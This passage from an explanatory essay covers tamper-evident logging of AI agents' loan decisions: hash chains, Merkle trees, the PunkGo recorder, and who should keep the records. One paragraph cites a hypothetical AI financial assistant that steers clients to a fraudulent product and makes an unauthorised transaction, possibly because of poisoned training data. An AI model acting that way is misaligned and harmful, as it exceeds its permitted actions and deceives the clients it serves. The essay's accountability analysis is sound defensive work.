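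Tamper evidence provides part of that check. It doesn't stop anyone from changing a log, but it makes the change detectable. In a hash chain, the software adds the previous entry's hash to each new entry, then calculates the new entry's hash from the whole line. Here the hashes are shortened to six characters:

```
1 | agent opened payslip_2.pdf    | previous: none   | hash: a41f7c
2 | agent extracted income 2150   | previous: a41f7c | hash: 5be903
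3 | scoring model declined 20817  | previous: 5be903 | hash: e27d18
```

Suppose someone at the lender changes the income in entry 2 to 3150. The hash of entry 2 then changes, say to c80a55, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 5be903. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will see that the two don't match.

Someone can get round this by recalculating entry 3 and every later entry. An ordinary laptop can do that for a million short entries within seconds, leaving a chain with no breaks. Deleting entries from the end is even easier. Deleting entry 3, for example, removes the refusal but leaves entries 1 and 2 as an unbroken chain.

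To prevent both, the lender has to give the latest hash to someone outside its control, for example by publishing it. If it published e27d18 that afternoon, any later version of the log has to contain an entry with that hash in the same place. A rewritten or shortened chain would lack that entry. The lender could then change or remove only the entries written since the last publication without being detected. With hourly publication and 137 applications a day, that is about six applications.

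The lender can delete personal data on schedule even though nobody may alter the chain. It can store the payslip elsewhere and put only a keyed hash of it in the chain, which will still work after the lender deletes the payslip at two years.

### A tree for a million records

A hash chain is an awkward way to prove that a single record belongs to a log. To check that entry 3 belongs to a log when the latest published hash covers a million entries, Moreau needs every entry after it, and those entries concern other people.

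A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. The software hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. For eight entries:

```
                 root
         1-4             5-8
      1-2    3-4      5-6    7-8
     1   2  3   4    5   6  7   8
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the lender gives Moreau the entry and the hashes for 4, 1-2 and 5-8. Moreau hashes entry 3 and joins the result with the hash for 4 to get the hash for 3-4. Joining that with the hash for 1-2 gives the hash for 1-4, and joining that with the hash for 5-8 gives the root. If this root matches the one the lender published, entry 3 was in the log when the lender published it, and nobody has changed the entry since.

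Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries and adds one hash to the proof. Twenty levels hold 2^20 entries, just over a million, so a proof needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The hashes reveal nothing useful about other applicants, provided each entry includes a random value that prevents anyone from guessing its contents.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) builds this kind of tree into PunkGo, a program that records what AI agents do on a user's computer. With 10,000 entries, a proof took 448 bytes, or 14 hashes. PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second, and half of them took less than 1.3 milliseconds. A company making a million decisions a day with nine log entries each would need about 104 entries a second, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

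The lender can also use the tree to prove, again with few hashes, that an old log is the beginning of a newer one. A regulator who has Monday's root can check on Friday that the lender has only added entries since then. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, uses the same structure. A dishonest lender could still keep two trees and show one to the regulator and the other to Moreau. They would find out only by comparing roots, which is a good reason to publish all roots in one place.

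### A perfect chain of wrong entries

If the document agent misreads a payslip, the chain will preserve the wrong figure. A published root proves that the entry contained the figure 2,150 euros on 9 December 2025, but not that Moreau earned that amount.

It also can't show that the lender logged everything. Consecutive numbers reveal a removed entry, but an event that never reached the recorder leaves no gap. Zhang addresses this by making every action that needs permission pass through PunkGo, which writes the entry. This is sensible, but it covers only the actions that take that route. PunkGo also depends on the agent's side for some of what it records. When an action runs code, the log stores a hash of the result that the submitter supplied.

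The best remedy is to compare the log with a record that somebody else keeps for another reason. If the model supplier bills the lender for 4,100 requests in a week and the log contains 4,060, 40 are missing. The number of refusal letters should match the number of logged refusals. In the Tesla case, the car had stored Tesla's confirmation of receipt, which disproved the theory that the car had sent nothing.

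### When three companies hold the pieces

So far the lender has held the whole log, but it rents its language model, and suppose it also rents the tool that turns a PDF into text. Evidence about application 20817 is then in three places:

| Who | What they may hold | What they may not want to share |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Payslips, tool calls, decision, officer's review | Signs of a careless review |
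| Tool vendor | Text taken from each file, errors, tool version | Known faults in the tool |
| Model supplier | Exact input, model version, server settings, reasoning trace | The reasoning trace |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a similar hypothetical case in which a financial adviser's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be a corrupted entry in the assistant's document store, which the firm can check, or poisoned training data, which only the model's provider can check. Outside regulators still have no standard way to request such evidence from a provider.

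A provider may have a fair reason to return only a summary of the reasoning trace, or nothing, because competitors could train their own models on the full trace. A summary is weaker evidence, since another model has usually written it and may have left out something important. As a compromise, the provider could return the full trace in encrypted form. The lender would store the file without being able to read it, and the provider would have to decrypt it for an investigator. This would prevent the provider from losing or rewriting the trace, although it could still lose the key.

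Once Article 25 of the Act applies, a provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the provider needs. The lender should use that agreement to require a shared identifier for each run, as Mahale also proposes, and a deadline for placing holds. It should also ask for a signed receipt with each response, with the time, model version, and hashes of the input and output. A receipt takes almost no effort to produce, and it prevents either side from later denying what they exchanged.

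### Records that users keep themselves

Zhang, by contrast, argues that people have a right to a complete, verifiable record of what AI agents do on their computers. People already have a right to see the data that others hold about them, and Zhang argues that they should also be able to see what software did in their name. Zhang adds that the AI Act's logging rules assume a central provider, but when someone runs an agent at home, there may be no company keeping a log.

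PunkGo treats the agent as untrusted. The agent can't change or delete past entries through the program, it can't act outside the limits its user set, and the user can require it to wait for approval before certain actions. This gives users good evidence in a dispute about what their own agent did.

It is much weaker evidence against anyone else. Zhang acknowledges that a user with full control of the computer could stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree. Preventing this would take special hardware that protects the program from the computer's owner, plus copies of the root held elsewhere, and PunkGo has neither yet. Suppose Moreau's own agent had uploaded the payslips. Moreau's log would show two files leaving at around 14:00, but the lender could reasonably ask whether Moreau had written that entry the night before the complaint. A root published on the day of the upload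 would settle that question, but it wouldn't show which file the lender's agent opened.

Having a record is also of little use to someone who can't read it. The Tesla's computer contained the snapshot, but an expert had to extract it, and greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened its controls so much that he couldn't do it today.

A simpler way to give loan applicants a record is for the refusal letter to list the main figures the lender used, such as "monthly income: 2,150 euros, from 1 payslip". With such a letter, Moreau would probably have noticed the mistake in December 2025 instead of eleven months later, and would have had a copy that the lender couldn't edit. This needs no cryptography and doesn't expose the applicant's data to anyone new. It would help less with the credit-limit system, whose decisions depend on far more figures than fit in a letter.

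### Three ways to keep the lender's log

**The lender keeps everything.** This is the cheapest arrangement and makes the fewest copies of personal data. Engineers can fix faults quickly because they don't have to ask anyone for access. If hashes are published, the lender can't secretly rewrite old entries. But it can still say it can't find them, and the penalty for that may be small, since Tesla's formal penalty for negligence was the plaintiffs' costs.

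**An outside company keeps a full copy.** The copy survives if the lender loses its own, and the lender can't quietly remove anything from it. However, payslips from 50,000 applicants a year would be in two places, and a company that archived logs for many lenders would be an attractive target for thieves. It would also depend on the lenders for its fees, as auditors depend on the companies they audit.

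**An outsider keeps an encrypted copy.** The lender encrypts each record before sending it, so the outsider stores files it can't read. The lender splits the key into three shares, keeps one, and gives one each to the financial supervisor and a consumer body. Any two shares open a record, so the supervisor and the consumer body can open records together without the lender, but neither can do so alone. If everyone destroys their shares when the retention period ends, the encrypted copies become unreadable wherever they are.

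If the files are sealed, the lender could send empty or useless ones for three years without anyone noticing, so the supervisor would have to open and check a few at random each month. A court could also order the holders to open far more records than anyone intended, as the ChatGPT case suggests.

The best choice for this lender is probably to keep the full log itself, publish a root every hour and send an outsider a sealed copy of the short record for each decision. At half a kilobyte each, a year of short records comes to 25 megabytes. The payslips would stay with the lender, since Moreau can supply another copy of those but not of the agent's steps. A shop that uses an agent to answer questions about opening hours doesn't need these measures.

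### What would settle the choice

The case for outside custody depends on how often companies fail to produce records and why, and one lawsuit isn't enough to establish either. A supervisor could find out by sending lenders applications from invented people, some with two payslips or another feature likely to cause a mistake, and keeping an exact record of what it sent and what came back. Months later, it would complain in the applicants' names, ask for their records, and count how many were missing, late or wrong. This would test whether the entries were true and whether the lender logged every event, neither of which hashes can test.

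Lenders would be assigned at random either to keep their own logs or to send out sealed copies as well. If records were missing in 5% of cases without sealed copies and 1% with them, about 285 requests to each group would normally be enough to detect the difference. The supervisor would need more, spread across many lenders, because one badly built index could lose every record at a company. The supervisor should also count leaks and improper reading in both groups, since sealed copies carry risks too.

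Why records go missing would matter more than how many do. If lenders lose harmless records as often as embarrassing ones, the problem is poor indexing, and regular search drills would fix most of it without creating another copy of anyone's data. If most of the missing records show a mistake, lenders shouldn't hold the only copy.
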